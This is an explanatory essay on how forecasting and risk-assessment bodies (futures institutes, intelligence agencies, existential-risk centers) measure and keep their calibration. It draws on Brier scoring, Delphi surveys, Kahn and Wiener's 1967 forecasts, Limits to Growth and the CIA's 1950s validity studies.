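# How research organizations on speculative risks can stay calibrated over time

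## What does calibration mean for a body that studies speculative risks?

A speculative risk is a possible harm with few or no past cases to estimate its probability from. Examples include a war between nuclear powers and an engineered pandemic that ends civilization. Three kinds of organization do much of the work on such risks. Futures institutes produce long-range forecasts, scenarios and computer models of how societies and technologies may change. Intelligence analysis units assess foreign threats for governments. In the United States, the most formal of these assessments is the National Intelligence Estimate (NIE), a joint written judgment by the intelligence agencies. Existential-risk centers publish papers, probability estimates and policy advice on threats of human extinction or permanent collapse.

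A weather forecaster who is too sure about rain finds out within the week, but someone who estimates the chance of nuclear war over the next century can go a whole career without an event that shows the estimate was too high or too low. Organizations that make such estimates still have to decide whether their judgment is getting better or worse, and what they should measure to do so is not obvious.

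### How to score a forecaster

The usual standard is calibration, the match between stated probabilities and how often the events occur. When a calibrated forecaster gives events a 70% chance, about 70% of them happen. Suppose an institute makes ten forecasts at 80% and six come true. It looks overconfident by 20 percentage points, but with only ten forecasts, even a perfectly calibrated forecaster would see six or fewer come true about one time in eight.

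The Brier score turns the comparison into a single number, the average squared gap between the stated probability and the outcome (1 if the event happened, 0 if not). Each of the institute's six hits scores $(0.8-1)^2 = 0.04$ and each of its four misses scores $(0.8-0)^2 = 0.64$, for an average of 0.28. Lower is better, so the institute did worse than someone who says 50% every time, who would get 0.25.

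Tetlock, Karvetski and colleagues (2023), in *Long-Range Subjective-Probability Forecasts of Slow-Motion Variables in World Politics*, break the score into parts:

$$\text{Brier score} = \text{calibration error} + \text{uncertainty} - \text{resolution}$$

The institute's calibration error is $(0.8-0.6)^2 = 0.04$. Uncertainty depends only on how often the events happen, and here it is $0.6 \times 0.4 = 0.24$. Resolution measures how well a forecaster gives higher probabilities to events that happen than to events that do not. The institute gave all ten events the same probability, so its resolution is zero.

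If six of ten events happen, a forecaster who knows the base rate (how often events of this kind have happened in the past) and gives each event a 60% chance has zero calibration error and a Brier score of 0.24, where lower is better. But her forecasts don't help anyone decide which events to prepare for. A second forecaster who gives 90% to the six events that happen and 10% to the other four scores 0.01. He is miscalibrated, since all of his 90% events happened and none of his 10% events did, but his forecasts are more useful.

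The same gap shows up in real forecasts. In 1988 and 1997 Tetlock asked specialists and non-specialists which countries would declare themselves nuclear powers over the next 5, 10 and 25 years. The specialists' Brier score averaged 0.034 and the non-specialists' 0.057. Their calibration errors were almost identical (0.002 and 0.003). Nearly all of the specialists' advantage came from resolution (0.046 against 0.023), meaning they were better at distinguishing countries like Pakistan from countries like Sweden.

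Brier scores from different sets of questions are hard to compare because some questions are easier than others. *Judging political judgment* (Tetlock and Mellers, 2014), discussing the strikingly good scores of Canadian intelligence analysts, pointed out that it is easier to score well on the weather in Phoenix than in St. Louis. Rare events make scores even harder to interpret. An example in *Pitfalls in Evaluating Language Model Forecasters* (2025) mixes 50 coin-toss questions with 50 questions about events that happen 5% of the time. A forecaster who predicts the rare events perfectly, but does no better than the base rate on the coin tosses, scores about 0.125. A forecaster who uses only the base rate for the rare events, but improves the coin-toss score from 0.25 to 0.20, gets practically the same result. A good average can therefore hide a complete lack of skill on the events a risk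 institute exists to study.

Scoring also needs numbers, and many organizations avoid them. *Can Humanity Achieve a Century of Nuclear Peace?* (Williams, Karger and colleagues, 2024) describes a survey in which readers took "a real possibility" to mean anything from 20% to 80%. Tetlock and Mellers, two psychologists who have spent years scoring political forecasts, suspect in *Intelligent Management of Intelligence Agencies* (2011) that analysts are vague partly to protect themselves, because critics cannot show that a forecast was wrong if it fits every outcome. Verbal forecasts can still be scored. In *Measuring the Forecast Accuracy of Intelligence Products* (2010), Lehner, Michelson and Adelman had several readers assign a probability to each verbal forecast, then asked experts who had not seen the forecasts whether the events had happened. Of 15 events that readers placed at about 60%,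 seven occurred; perfect calibration would have meant nine.

### What twenty quiet years can settle

All of this requires outcomes to compare forecasts with, and a body that studies catastrophes has almost none. Suppose one institute puts the chance of a global catastrophe at 1% a year and another puts it at 0.1%. If the annual risk $f$ is constant and each year is independent, the chance of at least one catastrophe in $T$ years is $1-(1-f)^T$. Over a century, that is 63% for the first institute and under 10% for the second.

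The probability of twenty years without the event is $0.99^{20} \approx 0.82$ if the risk is 1% a year, and $0.999^{20} \approx 0.98$ if it is 0.1%. Twenty such years would therefore favor the lower estimate by a factor of $0.98/0.82$, or about 1.2. A reader who began evenly split between the two institutes should then lean 55 to 45 toward the one with the lower estimate.

| Years without a catastrophe | Probability if risk is 1% a year | Probability if risk is 0.1% a year | Factor in favor of the lower estimate |
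|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 0.82 | 0.98 | 1.2 |
| 100 | 0.37 | 0.90 | 2.5 |
| 250 | 0.08 | 0.78 | 9.6 |

A single year with a catastrophe would favor the higher estimate by a factor of ten. That would roughly cancel the evidence from 250 years without one, provided anyone survived to update the estimates.

Real competing estimates are no easier to tell apart. Williams and colleagues asked 110 nuclear experts and 41 superforecasters (people with a record of high accuracy in forecasting tournaments) for the probability that nuclear weapons will kill at least 10 million people before 2045. The median expert said 5% and the median superforecaster 1%. If no such event happens by 2045, the evidence will favor the superforecasters' estimate by a factor of 0.99/0.95, or 1.04. Older surveys that Williams and colleagues collected imply annual risks from about 0.05% to 2.2%, a range that is wide partly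 because the surveys asked about different events. The highest figure comes from a 2005 survey of 79 security experts, whose median estimate was a 20% chance of a nuclear attack within ten years. No attack came, but that estimate had already implied an 80% chance of none.

Near misses may provide extra data when no nuclear war has occurred, but people count them differently. In the 1997 sample, Tetlock and colleagues found that forecasters who regarded nuclear deterrence as fragile also saw many more moments when the Cold War nearly turned nuclear, with a correlation of 0.79. A count of near misses is therefore weak evidence for a theory of deterrence that the person counting already holds.

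The same forecasters also estimated the probability that nuclear weapons would be used in combat. On average, proliferation specialists put the 25-year risk at 11%, and the others put it at 18%. After 25 years without nuclear use, the specialists have the better Brier scores. If nuclear weapons had been used before 2007, the specialists' same forecasts would have scored worse than the others', 0.85 against 0.73. The two groups' estimates for the whole century were nearly the same (40% and 42%), so even knowing for certain which group forecasts better would help little in choosing a long-run estimate.

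The Brier score also gives the best possible score to a forecast of zero in any year without a catastrophe. Even if the catastrophe happens, the score barely distinguishes a 1% forecast (0.980) from a 0.1% forecast (0.998). For this reason, Tetlock and colleagues recommend a logarithmic score for extreme risks. When the event happens, the penalty is $-\ln(f)$, where $f$ is the forecast probability. This is 4.6 for the 1% forecast, 6.9 for the 0.1% forecast and infinite for a forecast of zero. The logarithmic score gives forecasters a reason not to round small risks down to zero, but it doesn't make up for the lack of outcomes to score.

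### What organizations measure instead

Intelligence agencies have struggled with a milder version of this problem for decades. *How do we know if an intelligence analytic product is good?* (Riehle, 2025) describes three tests they have tried: whether the analysis met professional standards, whether its forecasts came true, and whether it changed a decision. Riehle, who spent over 30 years as a US counterintelligence analyst, considers all three flawed.

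Accuracy is hard to judge when forecasts are hedged or still open years later. It is also hard to judge when a warning prevents the event it predicted. According to Riehle, the Estonian general Martin Herem reportedly told his intelligence chief that failure was part of the job description, because if a warning leads to mobilization and the mobilization deters the attack, the warning looks like a false alarm. Influence on decisions is also an imperfect measure, because correct forecasts can be ignored. In October 1990, a US National Intelligence Estimate correctly forecast that Yugoslavia would break up within about a year, with severe ethnic violence, but it had little effect on US policy. A body that studies speculative risks also faces the opposite problem, since a frightening report can sway a minister whether or not it is true.

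With accuracy mostly out of reach and influence a poor guide, three substitutes remain in common use.

An institute can forecast events that will resolve within a few years and use its record on them as evidence that its longer-range views are reliable. This produces real scores, but it relies on skill carrying over from one kind of question to another, and the evidence for that is weak. In Tetlock's research, specialists beat non-specialists on nuclear proliferation, but specialists in border disputes and secession were no more accurate than non-specialists on those subjects. In the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament of 2022, accuracy on short-run questions had almost no correlation with views on long-run risk, according to the Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong*, so a good short-run record did not show whose estimate of extinction risk to believe.

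Smaller events of the same type are a somewhat better match. *The Returns to Science in the Presence of Technological Risk* (2023) contains a rough check on biosecurity experts and futurists who had estimated the chances of biological attacks by various groups over 2013–2022. Their low estimates summed to 1.23 expected attacks, their midpoints to 2.75 and their high estimates to 5.4. One attack apparently occurred. The high estimates look wrong, but the midpoints could easily be right, because if attacks arrive independently, an expected 2.75 yields one or none about a quarter of the time. A record on small attacks is also weak evidence of how well someone can estimate the chance of a pandemic that kills billions.

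Without waiting for events, reviewers can check whether a report weighed its sources, stated its uncertainty and considered alternatives. The Office of the Director of National Intelligence, which oversees the US intelligence agencies, does this every year with a random sample of their products. Graders mark each standard from 0 to 3, but Riehle reports that they normally skip the accuracy standard because accuracy is too hard to determine. High marks therefore show that analysts followed the rules, but the marks don't measure whether the rules make forecasts more accurate. In a chapter summarized in the National Research Council's *Intelligence Analysis* (2011), Tetlock and Mellers observe that analysts are often held accountable more for following procedure than for accuracy, on the assumption that accuracy will follow.

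Reviewing one's own work is also unreliable because people misremember their forecasts. Lehner and colleagues cite Tetlock's finding that political analysts' recollections of their own forecasts shifted 10 to 15 percentage points toward what happened. An analyst who said 60% would remember saying 70% if the event occurred and 50% if it did not. A team that relies on these memories in a lessons-learned meeting will conclude that its methods work, even if everyone is honest.

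Reciprocal scoring rewards forecasters for coming close to another group's forecasts, so nobody has to wait for the outcome. *Mechanisms for belief elicitation without ground truth* (2024) describes an experiment in which respondents did nearly as well under this rule as under ordinary scoring, and better than people who were simply asked for their views. But the experiment had to use questions with checkable answers. Nobody can check forecasts of extinction, and two groups that have read the same papers may agree on the same mistake. *The Returns to Science* draws on this kind of evidence when it favors superforecasters over domain experts, because participants with lower estimates of catastrophic risk were better at predicting what others would say. Being good at predicting colleagues' answers doesn't show that someone is good at predicting pandemics. It seems safer to treat disagreement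 between forecasters and experts as a rough gauge of uncertainty, as a Carnegie Endowment (2025) study of nuclear forecasting does.

### How judgment drifts

Without outcomes to correct it, an organization's collective estimate can move for reasons unrelated to the risk. The most common reason is probably hiring. People who think a danger is large are more likely to apply to study it, and *The Returns to Science* raises the possibility that pessimists choose to become risk experts and then get little feedback that would correct them. Doubters, meanwhile, stay away. The philosopher Hubert Dreyfus, for example, refused to answer "such a biased questionnaire" when invited to take the survey in *Future progress in artificial intelligence* (2025) on when machines would reach human-level ability, and he called it a waste of time. The organizers then pressed 28 other non-respondents for answers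 and got three. Those three answers gave no sign that the people who refused expected later dates, but three people are too few to settle the matter.

Funding can push in the same direction. Researchers at a center whose main donor believes a risk is urgent will find it awkward to report that the risk is small, and this awkwardness can affect which projects go ahead without anyone giving an order. Even measurement depends on such donors. Open Philanthropy, a foundation that has funded a good deal of existential-risk research, supported both the survey by Williams and colleagues and the write-up of Tetlock's old forecasts. Neither shows signs that the funding biased its results, and a superforecaster median of 1% is unlikely to help raise money.

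Advocacy can also push an organization to overstate risks, because alarm brings press coverage and meetings with officials. Tetlock and colleagues found that specialists in nuclear proliferation raised fewer false alarms than non-specialists, though they had expected specialists to exaggerate somewhat the dangers that made their specialty matter. When specialists gave a country more than a 50% chance of going nuclear, they were wrong 23% of the time, compared with 45% for non-specialists. This is decent evidence against the idea that expertise in a danger breeds alarm by itself. It is weaker evidence about institutions, since these forecasters answered anonymously and had no report to launch.

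An organization can also overcorrect after a public miss. Critics blamed US intelligence for failing to piece together the evidence before September 11, 2001, and soon afterwards for reading too much into the evidence on Iraq's supposed weapons of mass destruction. Tetlock and Mellers call this "accountability ping-pong". An agency criticized for missing a threat lowers its threshold for warning, then raises it again when it is criticized for the resulting false alarms.

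A unit that only moves its alarm threshold after each scandal is not learning. Suppose its evidence separates real threats from harmless cases by one standard deviation on a bell curve. With a middling threshold, it catches 69% of the threats and raises false alarms on 31% of the harmless cases. After a scandal it lowers the threshold, catching 84% of the threats but raising false alarms on 50% of the harmless cases. After the next scandal it raises the threshold, and the rates fall to 50% and 16%. Its ability to tell threats from harmless cases is the same throughout. To improve, it would have to catch more threats at the same rate of false alarms. Tetlock and Mellers argue that blame discourages this, because a unit that expects to be punished for errors has a strong incentive to keep its track record obscure.

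A threshold can also change without readers knowing. The Butler Report, from a British inquiry into intelligence on weapons of mass destruction, found signs that officials had estimated Iraq's capabilities on a worst-case basis that was "not always declared as such", according to the Iraq Inquiry's *Iraq WMD assessments, pre-July 2002*. Planning for a worst case can be sensible, but a reader who mistakes it for a best estimate will think the danger more likely than the analysts did.

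Drift toward understatement has equally ordinary causes but gets less attention. People find it hard to take seriously a disaster that nobody has ever seen, and *Agencies and Science-Experiment Risk* (2016) argues that this affects expert agencies too. Experts sometimes censor themselves about risk, and they absorb their profession's culture while believing they have none. Career choice can lower estimates as easily as raise them. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) raises the possibility that AI researchers rate the dangers of AI lower partly because they chose to build it. An institute that has just been harshly criticized for a false alarm also has a motive to withhold its next warning.

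An organization also can't fix the problem by lowering every estimate by a standard amount. The forecasters in Tetlock's study overestimated the risk of nuclear proliferation on average, while the 1997 group underestimated the risk of border changes and secessions.

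## How accurate were the forecasts of futures institutes?

Futures institutes have an advantage over organizations that study extinction, because the dates for many of their forecasts have passed. Since the 1960s, RAND and the Hudson Institute in the United States and government institutes in Japan have published thousands of forecasts, mostly about technology, and researchers have checked many of them. Graders judged about 45% of the forecasts on the best-known American list to be right, compared with about 70% in the Japanese surveys. But they used such different standards that the Japanese forecasts may not have been any more accurate.

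### How a Delphi survey works

Much of this forecasting relied on the Delphi survey, in which experts answer a questionnaire in two or more rounds and see the group's answers between rounds. RAND, a research organization that began by advising the US Air Force, developed the method. Gordon and Helmer (1964), in *Report on a Long-Range Forecasting Study*, used it to make forecasts up to 50 years ahead. They wanted experts' judgment without the drawbacks of a committee, whose members may follow the majority, give in to a persuasive speaker or cling to an opinion they have stated in public.

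Gordon and Helmer approached about 150 people, and 82 answered at least one questionnaire. Just over half of the 82 worked at RAND or consulted for it. The respondents served on six panels, covering scientific breakthroughs, population, automation, space, the prevention of war and future weapons. Each panel answered four questionnaires about two months apart, with 14 or 15 replies in a typical round.

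The panel on scientific breakthroughs first listed inventions that its members considered urgently needed and feasible within 50 years. Gordon and Helmer condensed the answers to 49 items. In the second questionnaire, each expert spread the probability of each item over periods running to 2013 and beyond. Gordon and Helmer then found the year by which each expert gave the item an even chance, and took the panel's median. For reliable weather forecasts, the median was 1975, and the middle half of the answers ran from 1972 to 1988.

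Gordon and Helmer considered this a reasonable consensus. In the third questionnaire they reported it to the panel, along with nine others, and asked anyone who strongly disagreed to say why. They also sent back 17 of the 39 items on which opinions still differed. In the last round, the experts saw the majority view of the items still in dispute next to the minority's reasons for rejecting it, and estimated once more. Two of the disputed items moved like this:

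| Item | Median after round 2 (middle half of answers) | After round 3 | After round 4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chemical control of some hereditary defects | 1993 (1982–2033) | 2000 (1989–2015) | 2000 (1990–2010) |
| Wide use of drugs that change personality | 2050 (1984–2050) | 2000 (1980–2033) | 1983 (1980–2000) |

On personality drugs, the minority argued that the change would take 50 years or more, because research had barely begun and the public would resist. After reading this, the panel shifted its median forecast to a date 17 years earlier. The answers also converged, but Gordon and Helmer were cautious about interpreting this because they had reworded items between rounds and the panel's membership had changed. Some of the earlier disagreement may have been about what the question meant.

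When a panel gives a median date for an event, it is forecasting a 50% chance that the event will happen by then, so a calibrated panel would see about half of its events happen by their median dates. If nearly all of them had happened by then, the panel would have been too cautious. The wording of the forecasts makes this difficult to check. For example, "reliable weather forecasts" could mean forecasts for the next day, which were fairly reliable by 1975, or forecasts for the following week, which were not.

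Some of the forecasts are easier to judge. The breakthroughs panel expected commercial synthetic protein within 40 years and controlled fusion power before that, but by 2004 no fusion plant was supplying electricity. The population panel did better. It expected population to grow more slowly than past trends implied and to level off without famine, and the growth rate has fallen a long way since the 1960s.

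The war panel's median forecast was a 10% chance of another major war within 10 years and 25% within 25 years. No world war followed, but as with the nuclear estimates in the previous section, this is only weak evidence of the panel's skill. A forecast of 5% over 25 years would have implied a 95% chance of no war, which is only about 1.3 times the 75% implied by the panel's forecast.

### Kahn and Wiener's hundred innovations

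Gordon and Helmer did not claim that their forecasts were reliable. Herman Kahn, a nuclear strategist who had left RAND and co-founded the Hudson Institute in 1961, was bolder. In *The Year 2000* (1967), he and Anthony Wiener listed 100 technical innovations that they called very likely by the end of the century.

In *What can past technology forecasts tell us about the future?*, Albright (2002) had eight judges with industrial and academic backgrounds grade the list independently. A grade of 1 meant a remarkable prediction that had come true, 2 a good one that had come true, 3 "not yet", 4 wrong and 5 "What were they thinking?" About 45% of the forecasts had an average grade of 2 or lower, which Albright counted as accurate.

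This rule is fairly strict. If six judges gave a forecast a 2, one gave it a 1 and one gave it a 4, the average would be 2.125 and the forecast would fail, even though seven of the eight thought it had come true. The judges differed greatly in how many forecasts they accepted and disagreed most about vague ones, such as "new techniques for keeping physically fit".

About 80% of the forecasts about computers and communications were correct, a much higher share than for the rest. The pervasive use of computers in business and direct satellite broadcasts to homes were among the four best-rated items on the list. The four worst included human hibernation, which appeared twice, and nuclear explosives for digging and mining. The economist John Kay, reviewing the same list, observed that anyone who had projected the pace of the 1960s forward would have expected too much change in almost every field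 except electronics.

Albright advises looking for sustained trends in underlying technologies, such as falling costs that make further innovation cheaper. This is sensible but easier to follow in hindsight, because in 1967 the speed of aircraft also looked like a sustained trend.

Kahn and Wiener wrote that for each of the 100 innovations on their main list, one could find a responsible opinion that it was very likely, and that they "would probably agree with about 90-95 per cent of these estimates." Muehlhauser (2016), in *Evaluation of Some Technology Forecasts from "The Year 2000"*, takes this to mean that they expected 90 to 95 of the innovations to happen. He supports this reading with a second list in the book, of 25 "less likely" innovations, which Kahn and Wiener described as even-money bets, give or take a factor of five. That implies probabilities between about 17% and 83%, so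 they should have put every innovation on the main list above 83%.

If they gave each of the 100 innovations a 90% chance and 45 happened, their Brier score was

$$0.45 \times (0.9-1)^2 + 0.55 \times (0.9-0)^2 = 0.45$$

That is much worse than the 0.25 for saying 50% every time. Muehlhauser also considers a more charitable reading, that "a great likelihood" might have meant as little as 65%. That would lower the score to 0.29, which is still worse than 0.25. For comparison, untrained people who say they are 90% sure of an answer to a general-knowledge question are right 70% to 80% of the time.

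### Japan's national surveys

Since 1971 the Japanese government has run a Delphi survey about every five years, a longer record than any other country's. Committees of experts draw up hundreds of topics, such as the development of an HIV vaccine, and a much larger group estimates when each will happen over the next 30 years. Respondents answer twice and see the overall results in between. Cuhls (2016), in *Shaping the Future*, notes that the method suited Japan because experts could settle conflicts of judgment "on paper", without confronting each other. Cuhls works at a German institute that collaborated on two of the surveys.

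The National Institute of Science and Technology Policy (NISTEP) took over the surveys in 1992 and began reviewing old topics that year. *Have Past Foresight exercises been able to correctly indicate future directions?* (Yokoo, 2011) describes a review of the five surveys published from 1971 to 1992. Twelve expert panels, which NISTEP had set up for its latest survey, marked each of the 4,320 topics as fully, partially or not realized. They judged about 70% to be fully or partially realized. The unrealized share, about 30%, did not shrink over time.

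The combined figure hides how few topics came fully true. The Institute for Future Engineering's *Study about the realization rate of the Delphi survey* (2011) contains the grades that experts gave about 20 years after each survey:

| Survey | Fully realized | Partly realized | Not realized |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1971 | 28% | 36% | 36% |
| 1977 | 21% | 63% | 16% |
| 1982 | 20% | 51% | 29% |
| 1987 | 16% | 55% | 29% |
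| 1992 | 10% | 58% | 32% |

The success rate of the 1992 survey is 10% if only full realizations count and 68% if partial ones count too. The topics became harder over time, so the fall in full realizations from 28% to 10% doesn't necessarily mean that the experts got worse. Respondents expected about 24% of the topics to be realized fairly soon in 1971, but less than 2% in 1992. The later surveys also had more topics about whether a technology would be in widespread use, which is hard to judge, and reviewers often settled on "partly realized".

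The reviewers applied the grade "partly realized" broadly. In 1992, respondents expected that cleaner energy and other measures would help balance the earth's heat budget by 2016. In 2009 the reviewers marked this forecast as partly realized, more than five years ahead of schedule, although the planet was still warming. They gave the same grade to a topic about discovering the neurobiological basis of human emotion.

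*Survey on the status of realization of future science and technology* (2023), a later review by the Institute for Future Engineering, improved the procedure by looking for documentary evidence. It covers 1,596 topics, most of them from the surveys of 1997 and 2001, plus 147 from 1992 that earlier reviewers had marked as unrealized. The researchers first searched press releases and news reports, then put the topics they could not settle to NISTEP's network of experts. People with experience of foresight work made the final judgments. About 70% of the topics were again rated fully or partly realized. However, "partly realized" still included vaguely defined topics if something of the kind had happened to some degree. The institute had also helped run the surveys, so the organizers were still assessing their own forecasts.

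The 70% also doesn't measure accuracy about timing. Respondents had given a year for each topic, but the panels that Yokoo describes did not compare it with the actual year, because the exact date of an advance is sometimes hard to pin down. Yokoo's examples suggest that the errors could be large. In 1977, respondents expected a practical way to stop cancer from spreading by 1993, 16 years later. In 1992, the topic appeared under two fields, with expected dates of 2007 and 2011, 15 and 19 years away. In the 2009 survey, over 30 years after the 1977 forecast, respondents expected a drug in 2023 and general clinical use in 2032, still 14 and 23 years away.

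Elsewhere in the life sciences, respondents were too cautious. In 1992 they expected 46 life-science topics to come about after 2010, but the reviewers judged that 29 of them had at least partly come about by the end of 2009. Yokoo suspects that experts assume an ambitious medical goal must take a long time.

Their worst miss was on cloning. In the 1997 survey, the median date for cloning livestock from body cells was 2015. In February 1997, just after the experts had answered, scientists in Scotland announced that they had already cloned a sheep, Dolly, from such a cell. Yokoo, writing for the institute that ran the survey, concludes that a median may fail to reflect "the prescient opinions of the minority". She does not report how many respondents expected cloning sooner, so there may have been no such minority in this case. If there was one, readers would have had trouble finding it, because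 the range given in the survey reports covers the middle half of the answers and anyone who foresaw Dolly would have been in the earliest quarter.

NISTEP also had an old forecast that was much closer. In 1971, respondents expected a technique for cloning laboratory animals from body cells by 2000. Although the other forecast concerned livestock, comparing the two would at least have raised the question of why experts had become so much more pessimistic in 26 years.

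Cuhls thinks that counting realizations is the wrong way to judge these surveys. Their purpose is to help people choose a future, so a forecast that persuades a government to drop a bad idea is useful even if it never comes true. Forecasts can also help bring about what they predict. In 1972, following the first survey's results, Japanese ministries signaled to companies that they should pursue the fax machine. The objection is fair, but it applies to the successes as much as to the failures. If some topics came true because ministries promoted them, the 70% partly measures the government's influence, and NISTEP should not be using it to estimate how reliable the experts' views are.

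The same sense of purpose helped the surveys last. Forecasting fell out of favor in most countries in the 1970s because forecasters had not foreseen the oil shock. Japan carried on for reasons that did not require the forecasts to be accurate. According to Cuhls, the view there was that an unpredictable future made it more important to keep information up to date and to shape events actively.

### Trends and scenarios

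Forecasts about the general direction of world politics are harder to grade than forecasts of inventions, which either exist or don't. The US National Intelligence Council started a public series called *Global Trends* in 1997, with each edition looking about 15 to 20 years ahead. Before publishing the edition on 2030 in 2012, the council commissioned academics to review the four earlier ones. According to the 2030 edition, the reviewers thought that the series had the main directions right, with China rising and Russia declining, but had tended to underestimate the speed of change, especially how fast China would gain power. They also wanted the council to give more attention to crises and sudden breaks, and to take America's central role less for granted.

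The criticism was useful, and the council published it in the report itself, but it doesn't measure the forecasts' accuracy. A forecast that a country will rise or decline has a fair chance of being right by luck, and without probabilities nobody can say how surprised the council should have been by the speed of China's rise.

Scenarios are also hard to judge for accuracy. *The Limits to Growth* (1972) used World3, a computer model built by a team at MIT that links population, food, industrial output, pollution and natural resources. The team ran the model under different assumptions. In the "standard run", which assumed no major change in policy, growth continued into the twenty-first century and was followed by collapse. Other runs assumed more resources, better technology or deliberate limits on growth. Critics at the University of Sussex soon attacked the model's assumptions, but later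 researchers have mostly examined how well its curves fit the data.

*A Comparison of The Limits to Growth with 30 Years of Reality* (Graham Turner, 2008) found that the data matched the standard run better than the runs with advanced technology or stabilized growth. *Update to Limits to Growth* (Gaya Herrington, 2021) used newer data and more variables, and found that the standard run was no longer among the two closest scenarios. One of those two ends in a collapse caused by pollution, while the other, which assumes rapid technological progress, has declines but no collapse.

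The change is not very surprising, because Herrington also found that the scenarios diverge strongly only after 2020. Before then, data that fit one scenario well usually fit the others reasonably well. Suppose one scenario puts industrial output in some year at 100, another puts it at 103, and the uncertainty in the data has a standard deviation of 5. Even a measurement of exactly 100 would favor the first scenario by a factor of only about 1.2. Nearly every scenario included growth, so thirty years of it provide little evidence about a later collapse.

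It is also unclear what would count as a wrong forecast. A scenario describes what follows if certain assumptions hold, and the MIT team did not assign probabilities to its runs. If a collapse never comes, a defender can say, perhaps correctly, that the world changed its policies or found more resources.

*Recalibration of Limits to Growth* (Nebel, Kling and colleagues, 2023) adjusted the model's parameters to fit the data more closely. The new version still ends in overshoot and collapse, but most of the peaks are higher and come a few years later. The researchers chose the parameters after seeing the data, which is normal practice when updating a model, but it means the better fit isn't a successful forecast. Testing the updated model will require keeping its parameters fixed and comparing its projections with future data.

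### What reviewers of long-range forecasts found

After his work on Kahn and Wiener, Muehlhauser looked for other systematic checks of forecasts made ten or more years ahead. He found only a few, all with serious limitations, as he reported in a 2019 article for Open Philanthropy. After this search, he commissioned a new study from researchers who had already done a large review with unusually transparent methods. That study, Mullins (2018), was also hard to learn from.

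Many of the old forecasts were too vague to judge. Others were precise enough, but the information needed to check them was hard to find. Forecasters rarely put numbers on their confidence, so their calibration usually couldn't be measured.

Most reviews also had nothing to compare the forecasts with. Muehlhauser points out that nobody had asked other informed people in 1967 how likely Kahn and Wiener's innovations were. If most of them would have given the business use of computers a 95% chance, that forecast deserves little credit. The Japanese surveys have the same problem, so their 70% could be better or worse than an intelligent outsider would have managed.

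The evidence is mixed on whether relying on people with more expertise makes forecasts more accurate. *Reliability of the Delphi Forecast of Technology* (Kondo and Hiromatsu, 1997) analyzed the 1992 Japanese survey and concluded that it would be more reliable if only specialists answered. But the paper appeared only five years after the survey, when most of the topics were not yet due. *The accuracy of technological forecasts, 1890–1940* (Wise, 1976) compared predictions with actual outcomes. Fewer than half of the American predictions it studied had come true or were on their way to doing so. General technical expertise was at best weakly related to accuracy, and expertise in the specific subject was unrelated to it.

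Wise also found that people were significantly worse at predicting the effects of new technologies than at predicting the technologies themselves. This matters for anyone who studies technological risks, because the harm a technology might do is one of its effects.

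## How accurate were intelligence units, and did keeping score help?

An intelligence agency can check most of its forecasts within a year or two, much sooner than a futures institute can check a list for the year 2000. Few agencies do so regularly. A Canadian unit did, and its forecasts proved accurate but somewhat too cautious. An earlier American program graded estimates in words and lapsed after about seven years. There is good evidence that agencies can measure their accuracy, but very little evidence that doing so improves it.

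### The validity studies

In the early 1950s, US agencies wrote a "postmortem" on each National Intelligence Estimate, listing the information they had lacked. The postmortems did not cover whether the judgments were right. In April 1955, the committee of agency heads that oversaw the estimates decided to add a second review, usually six months to a year later, to compare the estimate with what had happened.

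By 1962 the agencies had completed about 150 of these "validity studies", covering more than 200 estimates that they had helped to write. Sherman Kent, who ran the Office of National Estimates, led the effort with his deputy, Abbot Smith. A typical study had a summary of a page or two that described the judgments as valid, flawed or too early to assess. The summaries gave no percentages, and the declassified files have so far revealed no common standard for what counted as valid.

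Most of the studies concluded that the main judgments had held up. Some of the grading was generous, as when reviewers conceded that an estimate of Soviet science had missed specific developments but added that nobody expects intelligence to predict such things. Other grades were too harsh. An estimate on Algeria had given a somewhat better than even chance of a settlement within 12 months. No settlement came, and the reviewers marked the judgment incorrect. But a forecaster who gives events a 55% chance should expect 45% of them not to happen, so a single miss is weak evidence of a bad forecast. The reviewers' explanation was more useful than their grade. They thought the estimate had overrated France's willingness to face the situation, and had not foreseen the French government's turn to the right or the effects of the Suez crisis.

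In 1958 Smith reviewed more than 80 estimates on the Soviet Union from the previous eight years. He found that most of their hundreds of judgments were sound, but that three errors were truly serious:

- The estimates did not foresee how Soviet policy would change after Stalin's death in 1953, and analysts were slow to recognize the change once it had begun.
- They gave no hint that upheavals like those of late 1956 in Eastern Europe were possible.
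- They did not foresee the Soviet Union's intervention in the Middle East in late 1955.

Smith noticed that the most important errors were all political, and he thought they came from resistance to the idea that the Soviet bloc could change. Many of the other validity studies attributed errors to something similar, a failure to appreciate the strength of nationalism and popular unrest. A percentage would have hidden this pattern, because an agency that gets three of 300 judgments wrong scores 99% even if those three mattered most to its readers.

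The program seems to have ended in 1962, and no declassified memo explains why. Kent later recalled that his office was dismayed that it had not done a more convincing job and relieved when the agency heads let the studies peter out.

### Abbot Smith's case against a tally

In 1969 Smith explained in *On the Accuracy of National Intelligence Estimates* why he had given up on calculating a score. Nearly twenty years of estimates contained at least 25,000 judgments, most of them too easy to be worth counting. Even if 95% were right, he wrote, the figure would mean about as much as a major-league baseball team's batting average against amateurs. Many other judgments could not be checked. Some described what other countries would do if the United States took a step it never took. Others were partly right, or predicted events that American policy might have prevented in response to the estimate.

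The objection that there are too many judgments to review is the weakest of these, because a reviewer can take a random sample. If 95% of 400 sampled judgments were right, the margin of error would be only about two percentage points.

Smith was also puzzled about how to score the word "probably", which in his office meant a chance of about 60% or 65%. If the event did not happen, was the estimate 60% wrong? The question has no good answer for a single forecast, but a large group of forecasts can be scored, because 60 to 65 of every 100 events that analysts call probable should happen.

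Smith's point about easy judgments is much stronger, and it applies to every high score in this section. One remedy is to score only the important judgments, but a reviewer who picks those that looked difficult at the time will miss some serious errors. Smith wrote that an estimate in 1958 might easily have said in passing that no change was to be expected in relations between China and the Soviet Union. Nobody would have seriously questioned that judgment, and it would have been one of the worst errors on record.

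Judgments that can't be checked also remain a problem. In the 1970s, officials kept a running score of political estimates for a year and found this futile because half of the events never resolved. Lehner and colleagues suggest, though, that it may be possible to measure the effect of policy on outcomes by comparing the accuracy of forecasts that clearly influenced events with that of forecasts that clearly did not.

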